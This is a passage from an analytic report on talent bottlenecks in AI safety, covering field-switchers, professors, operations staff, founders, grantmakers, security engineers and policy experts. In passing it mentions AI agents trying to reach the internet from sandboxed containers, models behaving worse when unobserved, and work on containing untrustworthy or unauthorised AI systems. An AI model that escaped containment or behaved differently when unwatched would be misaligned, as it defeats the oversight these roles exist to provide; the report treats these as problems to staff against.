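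The main reason for doubt is that people who switch fields often do worse. Earlier research found that established scientists face a "pivot penalty" when they move into a new area, which people usually attribute to losing expertise, contacts and reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty even when people apply for doctorates, at which point they have little of these to lose. Applicants who wanted to change discipline were less likely to get in. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional research.

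This suggests that q could be lower for people who change fields, but it does not establish whether that is true in AI safety. Doctoral applicants bring much less with them than mid-career engineers or scientists do. A machine-learning researcher who moves into AI safety may also keep using the same methods, which is a smaller change than moving from one discipline to another.

Perhaps the most useful finding is that the admissions penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a letter from someone who published in the new discipline. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* calls this evidence suggestive, and applicants who can get such a letter may be stronger in other ways. Still, the finding is consistent with what AI safety employers say about trusting references from people they know. A short joint project with a safety researcher might help an experienced outsider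 more than another course.

### Recruiting established professors

*Industrializing a small field*, a post from August 2026, argues that funders should approach established scientists directly, using the Manhattan Project as a model. The head of the American uranium committee had received a British report showing that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, and locked it in a safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States and pressed people there until they took the analysis seriously. Vannevar Bush then obtained authority and money from President Roosevelt and personally recruited a few senior academics, including the presidents of MIT and Harvard, who in turn mobilised the physicists.

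The post argues that AI safety funders mostly publish a form and wait for people to apply. It suggests that they instead decide what work they need, find people who do something closely related, and ask what it would take for them to switch. Its example is Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who developed a way of protecting computations against "covert adversaries", meaning parties that are willing to cheat but do not want to be caught. Researchers who study how to verify agreements about AI have adopted this idea, but the post reports no public sign that a safety funder had ever offered Aumann and Lindell money to continue.

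Such recruitment adds senior researchers without the wait for training. Professors can also bring their research groups, and existing seniors then have less supervision to do than if those researchers had joined without a professor. The twelve active university groups that McAleese lists under a professor's name average about eight FTEs each. If ten more professors moved groups of that size entirely into AI safety, the field would gain about 80 people, roughly a tenth of the technical workforce.

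There is little evidence about how well this would work. The wartime comparison is weak because Bush had a wartime government's authority and the physicists were already experts in the science the bomb required. A tenured professor has no such reason to move, and may accept a grant while changing little more than how they describe their existing work. If expertise changes only gradually, as Cohen and Levinthal argue, it is probably also better to recruit people whose subjects are already close to the problem.

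The British government's Alignment Project has made a start by funding several cryptographers, including Vinod Vaikuntanathan. According to the post, they work mostly on watermarks, hidden backdoors and proofs that certain problems are hard to solve, and only one grant is explicitly for verification. It would be useful to know whether these cryptographers and their students continue to work on alignment after the grants end.

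## Operations leads, founders and grantmakers

An organisation can have money, a supervisor and a good candidate and still be unable to hire, because nobody has time to draw up the contract, arrange the visa and run the payroll. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that a missing head of operations can hold up research posts. In an invented example, a non-profit has ten staff, each of whom creates an hour and a half of such work a week. The director can spare only 15 hours a week, so the non-profit can't take on anyone else. A head of operations working 40 hours a week could support 26 people and give the director those 15 hours back. If four research posts stay empty for six months until that person arrives, the organisation loses two years of research work.

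### The shortage of generalists

Generalists run operations, programmes or organisations rather than doing research. Topaz and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, argue that a shortage of generalists is now the field's main bottleneck. They wrote on behalf of Kairos, which runs SPAR, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses many safety groups. Their evidence comes from two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months.

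Topaz and colleagues report that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants. Non-research posts often attract hundreds of applications, but only zero to five applicants meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety and general competence. They blame the training system. They expected about seven fellowships for non-research roles to produce around 300 fellows in 2026, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 from research fellowships. Aspiring researchers can see a series of programmes to apply for, but aspiring generalists typically run a university group and hope for a job offer.

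The fellowship numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because Topaz and colleagues also put the existing workforce at a few hundred generalists and a few thousand researchers. Generalists therefore have about as many training places per person as researchers do. The applicant figures are better evidence, although they are anecdotes from the organisations' own networks. Kairos and Constellation also had a reason to stress the shortage, because they were announcing the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists.

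Topaz and colleagues argue that an operations job can attract hundreds of applicants and still be hard to fill, depending on the type of work. Employers can usually hire outsiders for "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, which calls for professional expertise. "Soft ops", such as running a fellowship or matching people to jobs, calls for detailed knowledge of the field. Someone who invites speakers to an AI safety conference, for example, has to know whose research is good. Topaz and colleagues add that research fellowships rarely produce generalists, because these programmes tend to steer people who are open to other careers towards research.

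### How much a newcomer needs to know

Some employers think outsiders can pick up this knowledge quickly. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (Linnik and Ismaili, 2026) draws on seven interviews and one written reply from senior staff, mostly at governance organisations and field-building organisations, which help the field grow through work such as training newcomers and advising donors. Several participants said that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles within weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired someone with no AI safety experience to manage relations with outside institutions, and was very pleased with the result.

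Other participants put commitment to the mission first, because they thought a lack of it was harder to fix than a lack of knowledge. Linnik and Ismaili suspect that hiring managers sometimes mistake unfamiliarity with the field's vocabulary for a lack of commitment. The shortage was uneven. The leader of one small research organisation no longer had trouble with operations after filling the post through a referral.

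Linnik and Ismaili's second round of interviews covered seven people on the hiring side and 18 experienced professionals who had made serious efforts to enter the field. The professionals had about 15 years' experience on average, in areas such as law, government, technology and healthcare. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. Seven felt they could no longer keep trying, and five had started their own projects instead. Some described job adverts that combined several jobs into one or used titles that mean little outside the field. There were also eight accounts of interviewers who were still learning how to assess the candidate's profession.

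One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 applicants per round who seemed ready for the next stage, which seems to conflict with the zero to five that Topaz and colleagues report. This is probably partly because looking qualified on paper is a lower standard than meeting every core requirement. One of those requirements is knowledge of AI safety, so the size of the shortage depends on how much of that knowledge employers expect on the first day.

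Linnik and Ismaili disclose that they are themselves generalists trying to enter the field, and many of their later interviewees came forward after reading the first article. Such people are probably more frustrated than average. Still, experienced candidates do seem to be available. A career bootcamp organiser commented on the first article that the claimed shortage was surprising, because the bootcamp had many accomplished professionals who wanted to move into this kind of work.

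For most operations posts, the demand for familiarity with the field looks excessive. If a good outsider needs six weeks to learn the basics, an employer that searches for eight months to avoid those six weeks loses more time than it saves. Employers have better reason to ask for commitment, or to worry that a particular outsider won't learn that fast.

Field-building is a harder case, since a field-builder may decide whom to train or which organisations donors should support. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that this takes a great deal of unwritten knowledge, and that there are almost no pools of experienced candidates outside the community. One reader found the second claim astounding, given the decades of organising experience in the environmental, labour and religious movements. The review's author had been around AI safety for only four months when it came out, which is some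 evidence that newcomers can learn quickly. But those months included the field-building track of the Astra Fellowship, a full-time placement at Constellation, and the author could not imagine an outsider managing without something similar.

### Founders

Founders matter a great deal because the technical workforce has grown mostly through new organisations. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) argues that the field gives researchers more status than founders, and often better pay and access to advisers. Kidd also thinks that funders have discouraged new organisations from growing quickly, and that people who worry about catastrophes tend to be too cautious to start companies.

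The numbers in Kidd's argument come from MATS. Applications from mentors were growing by 120% a year and those from fellows by 80%, but the number of researchers in post was growing by only 25%. Kidd wants the field to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 in eight years, which would take annual growth of 33 to 78%. At 25% a year, it would grow about sixfold.

A shortage of founders could explain the gap between applications and jobs, but so could a shortage of supervisors or people each sending more applications. Kidd, who runs the kind of organisation the post praises, acknowledges the conflict of interest and describes the post as hot takes with less support than he would like.

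One commenter agreed that more people should found organisations but thought the argument weak, because anyone who simply wants the field to be bigger can join a large employer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb plenty of people. The commenter also expected that young people encouraged to start something in AI safety would mostly end up building training environments to sell to the labs, which might make matters worse. The commenter thought good founders need their own understanding of the problem, and should show it by publishing or learn it from a mentor who has published. Kidd replied that he knew of only two harmful start-ups of this sort from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The commenter answered that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more such start-ups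 would appear.

Bergal (2026), who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many of the marginal hires at organisations such as METR, GovAI, UK AISI and Anthropic's safety teams could found an organisation that brings people into the field, or be an early employee of one, and would do more good that way. Bergal reasons that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to enter the field has nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution.

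The size of this multiplier depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a researcher gives up one year to recruit someone who then works for ten, the field gains nine years. If the recruit would have arrived two years later anyway, the gain is one year. If the recruit takes a post that an equally good applicant would have filled, the field loses a year. There are already several fellows for each post, so projects that attract more juniors are the most likely to cause that loss. Projects that create posts or bring in senior people look much better.

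Bergal's main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded. The most common answers were university groups (25%) and 80,000 Hours (20%). This is decent evidence that such programmes influence people, but the team found some respondents through the same organisations, the respondents knew who was asking, and the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. Buck Shlegeris, head of the research group Redwood, told Bergal that people able to do this work should strongly consider it, but that he did not know how many of the marginal hires were able to do it.

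Nobody has good data on whether founders are scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotes and general reasoning, and guessed that at most a few dozen organisations start each year and that only a few of those have much impact. Incubators, which give founders advice, contacts and sometimes money, include Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures and the Constellation Incubator. None of them seems to have reported a lack of promising applicants. They may also overlook some promising founders, because applicants usually need credibility to get in, and people in AI safety normally earn it through research.

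A shortage of founders would be hard to detect, because organisations that don't exist yet don't advertise vacancies. The closest thing to an advert is Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to launch ambitious safety initiatives. It suggests that a large funder has more ideas and money than it has founders to use them, at least for the kind of projects it wants.

### Grantmakers

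In March 2026 Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. Including programme leaders and advisers raised the figure to between 70 and 90. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. The lower end looks too low, because Bergal describes Coefficient Giving's 11-person capacity-building team as a third of its AI grantmaking capacity, which implies about 33 people at that funder alone.

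Grantmaking teams have grown quickly from a small base. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, but only six of the ten work on AI and the other four work on nuclear risk (*Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, 2025). Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in the year to November 2025. It then had only three grant investigators, who were on course to give away more than $140 million that year (Mendel, *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, 2025).

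A shortage of grantmakers can look like a shortage of money. For example, a funder might have $100 million and four grantmakers, each able to investigate 25 proposals a year. Suppose it receives 200 proposals for $1 million each, and 80 of them deserve funding. The grantmakers have time to investigate 100, find 40 good ones and spend $40 million. The founders of the other 40 good projects reasonably conclude that the field is short of money, although $60 million is unspent. Another $50 million wouldn't lead to any more grants, but a fifth grantmaker would lead to about ten.

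In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026), who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, expects a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year. He says that when the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

The blogger Scott Alexander was unconvinced, and in a comment on the post he named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people like him for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars to groups that seem good and underfunded. He asked why Coefficient Giving can't do the same if that works.

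Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might be waiting for a busy grantmaker, or have found new uses for money since its last grant. Both are problems of staff time. It might also want other funders so that it doesn't depend on one, or want to spend more on things that are worthwhile but fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. More grantmakers at Coefficient Giving would not solve these last two problems. So "money isn't scarce" means there is enough for the projects that one dominant funder rates most highly.

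The shortage also results partly from how that funder chooses to work. Coefficient Giving closed a call for AI governance proposals so that its staff could spend more time identifying gaps, designing projects and searching for founders. Muehlhauser says this takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. But it can also produce more founders, so the shortages of grantmakers and founders are hard to separate.

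Coefficient Giving could hire more people by accepting weaker candidates. Mendel was the only candidate left when he got his offer, and he says that when a candidate declines an offer, the team usually makes one fewer hire. His team looks for people who could succeed as researchers, but most of them would rather do research. The team was willing to lower its standards slightly but feared that lowering them a lot would do long-term harm. Mendel acknowledges that this may be the wrong choice.

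It is unclear how much experience grantmaking requires. Hazell had told Alexander that the main shortage was of people with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Muehlhauser disagreed, and named four colleagues who had joined at or near the start of their careers and moved large sums within 18 months. A reader noted that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser also said that his team could take only so many early-career people before it needed more managers, so grantmaking, like research, is limited by how many people it can supervise.

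Complaints about grantmaking capacity go back to at least 2023, when the head of technical AI safety grants at what was then Open Philanthropy estimated in the post *New roles on my team* that the previous year's grants came to about $25 million and that more staff could readily double them. The people making this case today have an interest in it. Mendel and Muehlhauser were both recruiting, and *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours that foresees a need for dozens more grantmakers, discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the author's former employer. But a funder seems unlikely to invent a reason for failing to spend its money, and Longview was also advertising for up to three more AI policy grantmakers in June 2026.

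Funders can also increase how much their existing grantmakers give out. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes shorter investigations, larger grants and a rule that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for him to set up an institute. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its staff can hardly have grown that fast, so the changes must have raised the amount each grantmaker gives out. Larger grants explain some of the rise, but they do little for small projects that need someone to read their proposals.

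*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists Manifund, a platform where individuals decide on grants independently, sometimes within days, and a training organisation that began making fast grants to new projects and individuals in 2026. BlueDot was also preparing a course on grantmaking that year, according to *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, a post by the person developing the course. The post notes that people with the best sense of what the field lacks usually already have important jobs and rarely want to leave them. Part-time grantmaking might suit them better than a full-time job. A reader of Mendel's post approached about ten possible candidates for his team. Many did not want to give up research but would have considered making grants on the side.

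## Which technical skills are hardest to hire

The hardest technical staff for AI safety employers to find seem to be experienced security engineers and engineers who can run very large AI systems. Junior researchers who can run experiments are much easier to find. The evidence comes mostly from job adverts and the opinions of people close to the field, and some of it conflicts with this. In 80,000 Hours' 2025 survey, none of the four hardest profiles to find was a technical specialism.

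### What the adverts ask for

The largest collection of adverts is the 80,000 Hours job board. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers the board's AI safety and security adverts from March 2023 to March 2026. 80,000 Hours tags each advert with one or more skills. Research is the most common, at 43% of adverts, followed by policy (24%), software engineering (21%), operations (19%) and information security (19%), which means protecting computers and data from unauthorised access.

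AI companies advertise for a different mix of skills. Of their 645 posts, 49% had the security tag, 39% the software engineering tag and 37% the research tag. About 12% of posts from all other employers combined had the security tag.

80,000 Hours lists only the posts it considers important, so this does not mean that half of all vacancies at AI companies are in security. During this period, it also decided to list only security and direct safety work from OpenAI. That decision can't fully explain the share, because it was also 46% at Anthropic, which had the most posts in the group. But 80,000 Hours selects Anthropic's posts too.

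The number of adverts is also weak evidence of how hard the posts are to fill, because growing teams may advertise for a skill often even if they find people easily. The tags are broad as well. None of them covers interpretability or theory, and about a quarter of the research posts also have the policy tag, which means many research posts have little to do with machine learning. Individual adverts show more clearly what employers require.

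### Researchers and engineers

An experimental researcher might test whether a model behaves worse when nobody seems to be watching, then work out what the results mean. Labs, government institutes, universities and small non-profits all employ such people, and most technical fellowships train them. UK AISI's advert for its alignment red team, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, covers roles from junior to principal level. Applicants need at least a year of professional programming and one substantial safety or security project on frontier models. A software engineer who has done a good fellowship could meet these requirements. Experimental research is therefore mainly short of people who can direct and supervise it.

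Research engineers need experience that fellowships rarely provide. A fellow typically writes code for one project, while an engineer at a lab has to change a system without disrupting the work of the hundreds of people who use it. Employers told MATS Research that engineers also need to judge how long code has to last, because a quick experiment and a tool that colleagues will use for years call for different standards. People mostly learn this in industry. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes an engineer who has shipped good code at a large technology company or fast-moving start-up and can turn a vague request into a working system.

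Evaluation infrastructure is a more specialised kind of engineering. METR may run a model on thousands of tasks at once, each in its own container, a sealed-off environment in which the model can run programs. Engineers have to keep those containers running, manage the cloud accounts and control who has access. METR's (2026) advert for a cloud engineer to do this work requires at least eight years' experience with cloud infrastructure and lists familiarity with AI safety only as a bonus. METR also trains a few newcomers. *Platform Engineer Intern* describes a placement in which interns help maintain the platform and have to learn many things on their own. Nearly everything METR does runs on this platform, so a vacancy on the infrastructure team could slow researchers across the organisation.

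Newcomers can learn interpretability on small models that anyone can download, but studying the largest ones takes a lot of engineering. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* describes engineering and infrastructure as a bottleneck for the company's interpretability research. Its engineers build tools that record or alter a model's internal activity while it produces an answer, and systems that process petabytes of these recordings. Anthropic asks for five to ten or more years of software experience but no research experience. It compares the work to training and running a commercial language model, so a strong candidate could probably also get a job building those, at Anthropic or elsewhere. Start-ups may add to the competition, since 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports that a lot of funding is available for companies working on interpretability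 and security.

Theorists, who might try to prove that a safety method works under certain assumptions, usually train through a doctorate in mathematics or computer science. It is hard to tell whether they are scarce, because funders recruit some of them by offering grants to established mathematicians and cryptographers, who never appear in vacancy data. Abbey Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving, thinks experts in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) could help achieve very high security standards. But in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver warns that academic security researchers are not always easy to fit into projects that have to produce something usable. The main shortage may be of suitable posts for theorists.

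### Why outsiders struggle to get production jobs

Implementation jobs at the labs involve changing the models that customers use. Suppose a researcher finds a training method that halves the number of harmful answers from a small open model. Before a lab can use the method, an engineer has to make it work in the lab's own training system and check that the lab's model still follows instructions, writes good code and gets facts right. If the method makes the model refuse ordinary chemistry questions, the engineer has to fix that without bringing the harmful answers back.

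MATS Research reports that people cannot study this work outside frontier labs. An outsider can practise the first part, reducing harmful answers, on an open model. But the trade-offs an engineer faces depend on the company's code, internal tests and customer usage data, which are normally private. The work also requires senior engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop.

These obstacles help explain why labs mostly fill such posts internally. Someone who has spent three years on the company's training system already knows how it works and what standard its code has to meet, and mainly needs to learn about the safety problem. A former fellow knows the safety problem but has to learn the system and its coding standard, which takes longer. Labs may also never advertise the posts they fill internally, in which case vacancy counts understate the amount of production work.

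A fellowship inside a lab does not solve the problem either. Fellows in Anthropic's four-month programme mostly use open models and public interfaces, and aim to produce a paper. Employers suggested to MATS Research that training programmes could give fellows a large shared codebase and computing cluster, where they would learn to navigate other people's code and submit changes for review. This would teach habits that every large engineering team needs, but not the details of any one company's systems.

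Labs hire some people from outside AI safety for work close to their products. *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* advertised several jobs, at different levels of seniority, helping to prevent dangerous misuse of the company's models. Applicants needed a strong machine-learning background but no safety experience. An engineer from another technology company may therefore have a better chance at these jobs than an AI safety fellow who knows far more about the field.

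### Security specialists

Security is where the evidence of a shortage is strongest. Chaver did what Chaver calls a relatively shallow investigation of the field and identified five neglected problems:

- preventing the theft of, or tampering with, models, including their weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run a copy);
- controlling who can use a model's dangerous abilities;
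- verifying what large computing centres are being used for;
- getting useful work out of AI systems that might be untrustworthy;
- preventing, detecting and stopping AI systems that run without permission.

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have made significant contributions to these problems with the most extreme risks in mind, equivalent to 40 to 60 full-time staff, or at most a tenth of the technical workforce McAleese counted. Other parts of security have more people. Chaver's estimate for protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids, from AI-assisted attacks is 150 to 200, and he also considers red-teaming and tests of models' hacking abilities relatively well staffed. The scarcest people are mid-career engineers who have worked on security at a frontier lab, a very large cloud company or a national security agency.

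80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a career guide updated in 2026, similarly describes a general shortage that is worst in infrastructure security, hardware and verification (checking that companies and countries follow rules on AI). The guide thanks Chaver for help, so the two sources are not independent. But AI safety experts also ranked security specialists first in the 2023 survey by Justen and colleagues, years before either source appeared.

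In recent adverts, some employers ask for years of experience as well as specialist knowledge. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) is a job designing the systems that protect model weights and training data, and it requires at least eight years in software engineering and deep security expertise. Another Anthropic post, in threat intelligence, requires five years of practical work against sophisticated attackers and detailed knowledge of particular government or criminal groups. Anthropic first published the security engineering advert in February 2026 and was still updating it in August. This might mean that the company could not find anyone, but the advert has no closing date and Anthropic may be hiring several people from it.

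For its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* post, which had a July 2026 deadline, UK AISI instead looks for a strong software engineer who thinks like an attacker. The person hired spends at least the first year securing the institute's own systems. The institute expects to teach much of the specialist knowledge on the job, which opens the post to many more people, although they should normally have lived in the United Kingdom for five years to get the necessary clearance.

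*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that develop security talent. For people early in their careers, 80,000 Hours recommends general fellowships such as MATS, Astra and SPAR, as well as university groups that specialise in AI security. Anthropic's fellowship also includes security projects. None of these can provide the eight years' experience that Anthropic requires, which a graduate who started work in late 2026 would not have until late 2034.

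Retraining experienced security professionals is much faster. 80,000 Hours thinks that most could learn what they need about AI on their own or at work, and advises them to start applying immediately. It also warns that they may have few colleagues with a security background and will often work without much feedback. Chaver's funder offers grants to people who need time to make the change, and Heron, an advisory organisation, specialises in security careers.

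### Security hiring after Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic delayed the public release of its Mythos model because it could find and exploit software flaws. 80,000 Hours reports that Mozilla's Firefox team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in the whole previous year. If AI systems can find flaws this quickly, employers may need fewer people to look for them, but may also need more people for a while to fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

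Most of the work that Chaver considers neglected goes beyond finding bugs. An engineer who protects model weights has to decide which staff and programs can access them, how to divide up the network and what to do if an employee's account is stolen. AI systems can help with all of this, but a company worried that its models might misbehave has a reason not to let them design their own restrictions. In *Security Engineer*, METR says it expects increasing pressure from "external actors and internal agents" and wants someone to help contain the AI agents it tests.

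Anthropic, METR and UK AISI, which all work with advanced models before the public can use them, were advertising for security engineers in the summer of 2026. Anthropic still wanted eight years' experience four months after it announced Mythos. These employers evidently did not think AI had made experienced security staff unnecessary, though we can't tell from a few adverts whether they were hiring fewer people because of AI.

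The wider market looks worse for beginners. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 26.4% fewer American cybersecurity job adverts than in the same months of 2025. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that senior roles grew 65% across the G7 countries, but junior roles only 5.9%. One source shows a fall and the other a rise, so they must be measuring different sets of jobs. Neither isolates the effect of Mythos, and CyberSN's period begins three months before the announcement.

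Moving into AI security still looks like a safe choice for an experienced engineer. It is riskier for someone who would need several years of training first, because AI systems may be able to do the work by then. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* supports new training programmes in security, but says their value depends on whether this happens and calls for a good forecast.

### Skills that are rare everywhere

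Some skills are common in the wider economy but rare among people who want to work on AI safety, so an employer can get them by persuading outsiders to move into the field. When a skill is rare everywhere, a safety team has to either train people itself or compete with every other company that wants that skill.

Job adverts give some indication of why a post is hard to fill. If an employer requires a safety project, as UK AISI's red team does, many capable machine-learning researchers are ineligible until they have done one. If it accepts people with no background in safety and still can't fill the post, the skill is probably scarce, or the people who have it don't want the job. Anthropic's interpretability team seems to be in this position, since it requires no research experience and still describes engineering as a bottleneck.

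The table gives a rough judgement for each skill. Only a few adverts and interviews support most of the entries.

| Skill | Supply outside AI safety | What safety employers lack |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental machine learning | Large | People who can lead and supervise safety research |
| Research engineering | Large | Experienced engineers who care about AI risk |
| Evaluation infrastructure | Large for general cloud skills | Senior cloud engineers willing to move |
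| Interpretability | Small for engineers who have worked on very large models | Engineers more than new researchers |
| Information security | Large in general, small for defence against governments or for AI hardware | Mid-career specialists, especially those who also understand machine learning |
| Theory | Fairly large in mathematics and cryptography | Unclear |

Security has both kinds of shortage. A bank's security engineer could probably learn enough about AI within months to be useful to METR, and the fall in American adverts for security jobs may make such people easier to recruit. People who have defended a large AI computing cluster against a foreign intelligence service are hard to find anywhere. 80,000 Hours notes that relatively few people have both security skills and AI expertise, even inside frontier AI companies, so a non-profit that recruits one of them from a lab may just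 leave the lab short instead.

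## People who know both AI and government

Policy employers, like security teams, have trouble finding people who know two fields. Many people understand how AI systems work and how developers test them, and many know how agencies, legislatures and standards bodies make decisions, but few know both.

### A rule on incident reports

Suppose a state agency is writing a rule on when AI developers must report a safety incident. It first has to define an incident. During a test, for example, an AI agent might try to reach the internet from a container that is supposed to be offline. Someone who has run such tests would ask whether the test was meant to tempt the model, whether the attempt worked and how often this happens. One company might have to send thousands of reports if the definition covers every attempt, but the agency won't hear about near misses if it covers only actual harm.

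Someone who has worked in government would ask other questions about the same draft. Does the law allow the agency to define the term? Can journalists get the reports through a public-records request? If so, companies will write as little as possible. Does another agency already require a report on the same event?

Setting a deadline for reporting AI incidents takes knowledge of both AI and government. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published in November 2026 by the trade publication The Paypers. An engineer knows that it may take more than three days to work out from the logs what a large group of agents did, and a lawyer knows that a company can delay its deadline if the time is counted only from when it "determines" that an incident has happened. Together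 they might ask for a short notice first and a full account later.

When a report arrives, the agency needs someone who can judge whether the company's explanation is plausible and which records would confirm it. It also needs someone who knows whether the agency can demand those records. The agency may also want to refer to existing guidance, such as the key practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal body, lists for responding to incidents in AI training and testing. Officials who want such guidance to suit their own rule have to know how to influence it while it is still a draft.

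### What governance employers say they lack

People interviewed by MATS Research in late 2025 said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works. These candidates may not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what regulatory tools are available. Interviewees thought that reading could teach only part of this, because a sense of political timing and relationships with people in both parties come from working in government. They also wanted people who could explain technical issues to non-experts, accept partial wins and persist through frustrating processes. Their views are plausible, but the sample was small.

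*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* summarises the most detailed earlier evidence, Sam Clarke's 2023 survey of governance hiring. In that survey, non-profits, think tanks and labs mostly wanted researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda, and some lab teams wanted people to help put policies into practice. Newer, unpublished information in the same review suggests that employers now want people who combine technical and policy knowledge, as well as experienced political operators. That change would make sense, since legislatures have since passed laws that somebody has to carry out. But the sources differ so much that the apparent change may only reflect who answered.

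### Policy fellowships

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, and gives a guess of mid-hundreds for the number of people who finish them each year. The best-known ones are extremely hard to get into. IAPS (2025) reports choosing 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants, about 0.5%. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 in 2024, and hosted 81 fellows that year (74 in the director's introduction), which is also about 0.5%. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, received 9.5 times as many applications for its research fellowship as in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

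Despite a sharp rise in applications, GovAI's acceptance rate did not fall in 2025, because the number of fellows grew by 125%. Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that at least a few policy fellowships left places unfilled, possibly because many applicants don't meet the basic requirements. A programme open to people from any background will attract thousands of applicants, but only a small fraction may have the judgement and writing ability it requires.

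IAPS is expanding too. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* describes a three-month programme for up to 45 people that pays $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows. Applicants need neither technical expertise nor policy experience. Fellows on the research track write a substantial piece of policy research, while those on the applied track might run workshops, help assess grant applications or work on memos. More than half of the previous cohort extended their stay by 4 to 12 weeks, which suggests that three months is often too short.

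About 60% of GovAI's alumni are in a longer-term AI governance role a year after the fellowship, and most of the rest are studying, in temporary jobs or working in other fields, including other parts of AI safety. This is lower than the 80% that Clay estimated for nine fellowships together, but GovAI's figure is more informative because GovAI uses a stricter definition and a fixed date. Some people go through several programmes before they settle. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 32% of alumni of Talos, a European policy fellowship, had done at least one other fellowship, compared with 21.5% across all nine.

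Policy fellows also seem to outnumber the posts. At the growth and departure rates assumed earlier for the whole field, the non-technical organisations on McAleese's list would open 150 to 200 posts a year, or about one for every three fellows if 500 finish. There may be fewer fellows per post than this, because fellows can take jobs in government departments and companies that are not on the list. But the think tanks can't take on many people. GovAI grew from about 30 to 40 full-time staff in 2025, LawAI's core team grew from 20 to 28, and IAPS took on 10 people.

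### Barriers to government jobs

People with the skills for a government job may still be ineligible for it. Many US posts are open only to citizens, which rules out a large share of the AI experts living in the country. The work is also tied to particular cities, mainly Washington and Brussels, and some posts require a degree in law or policy. Fellowships help only a little. IAPS accepts remote fellows from many countries but can't provide work visas for the United States or Britain. One reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that the few opportunities open to applicants worldwide were for technical people.

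LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the US government could bring in AI experts during a crisis, reports that the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive material can take from six months to more than a year. Past drug use can disqualify people or put them off applying. Many experts also hold shares or options in AI companies, and few would want to sell them for a short government appointment. Delay does less harm when an agency is filling a permanent post than in an emergency, but an applicant with another offer may not wait six months.

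Pay is the other obvious obstacle. In December, NIST (2025) advertised for a research scientist at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, at $120,579 to $195,200. METR's advertised pay for an evaluator starts at $286,000. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a report from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000. Even an official at the top of the scale would therefore earn less than METR's minimum for an evaluator.

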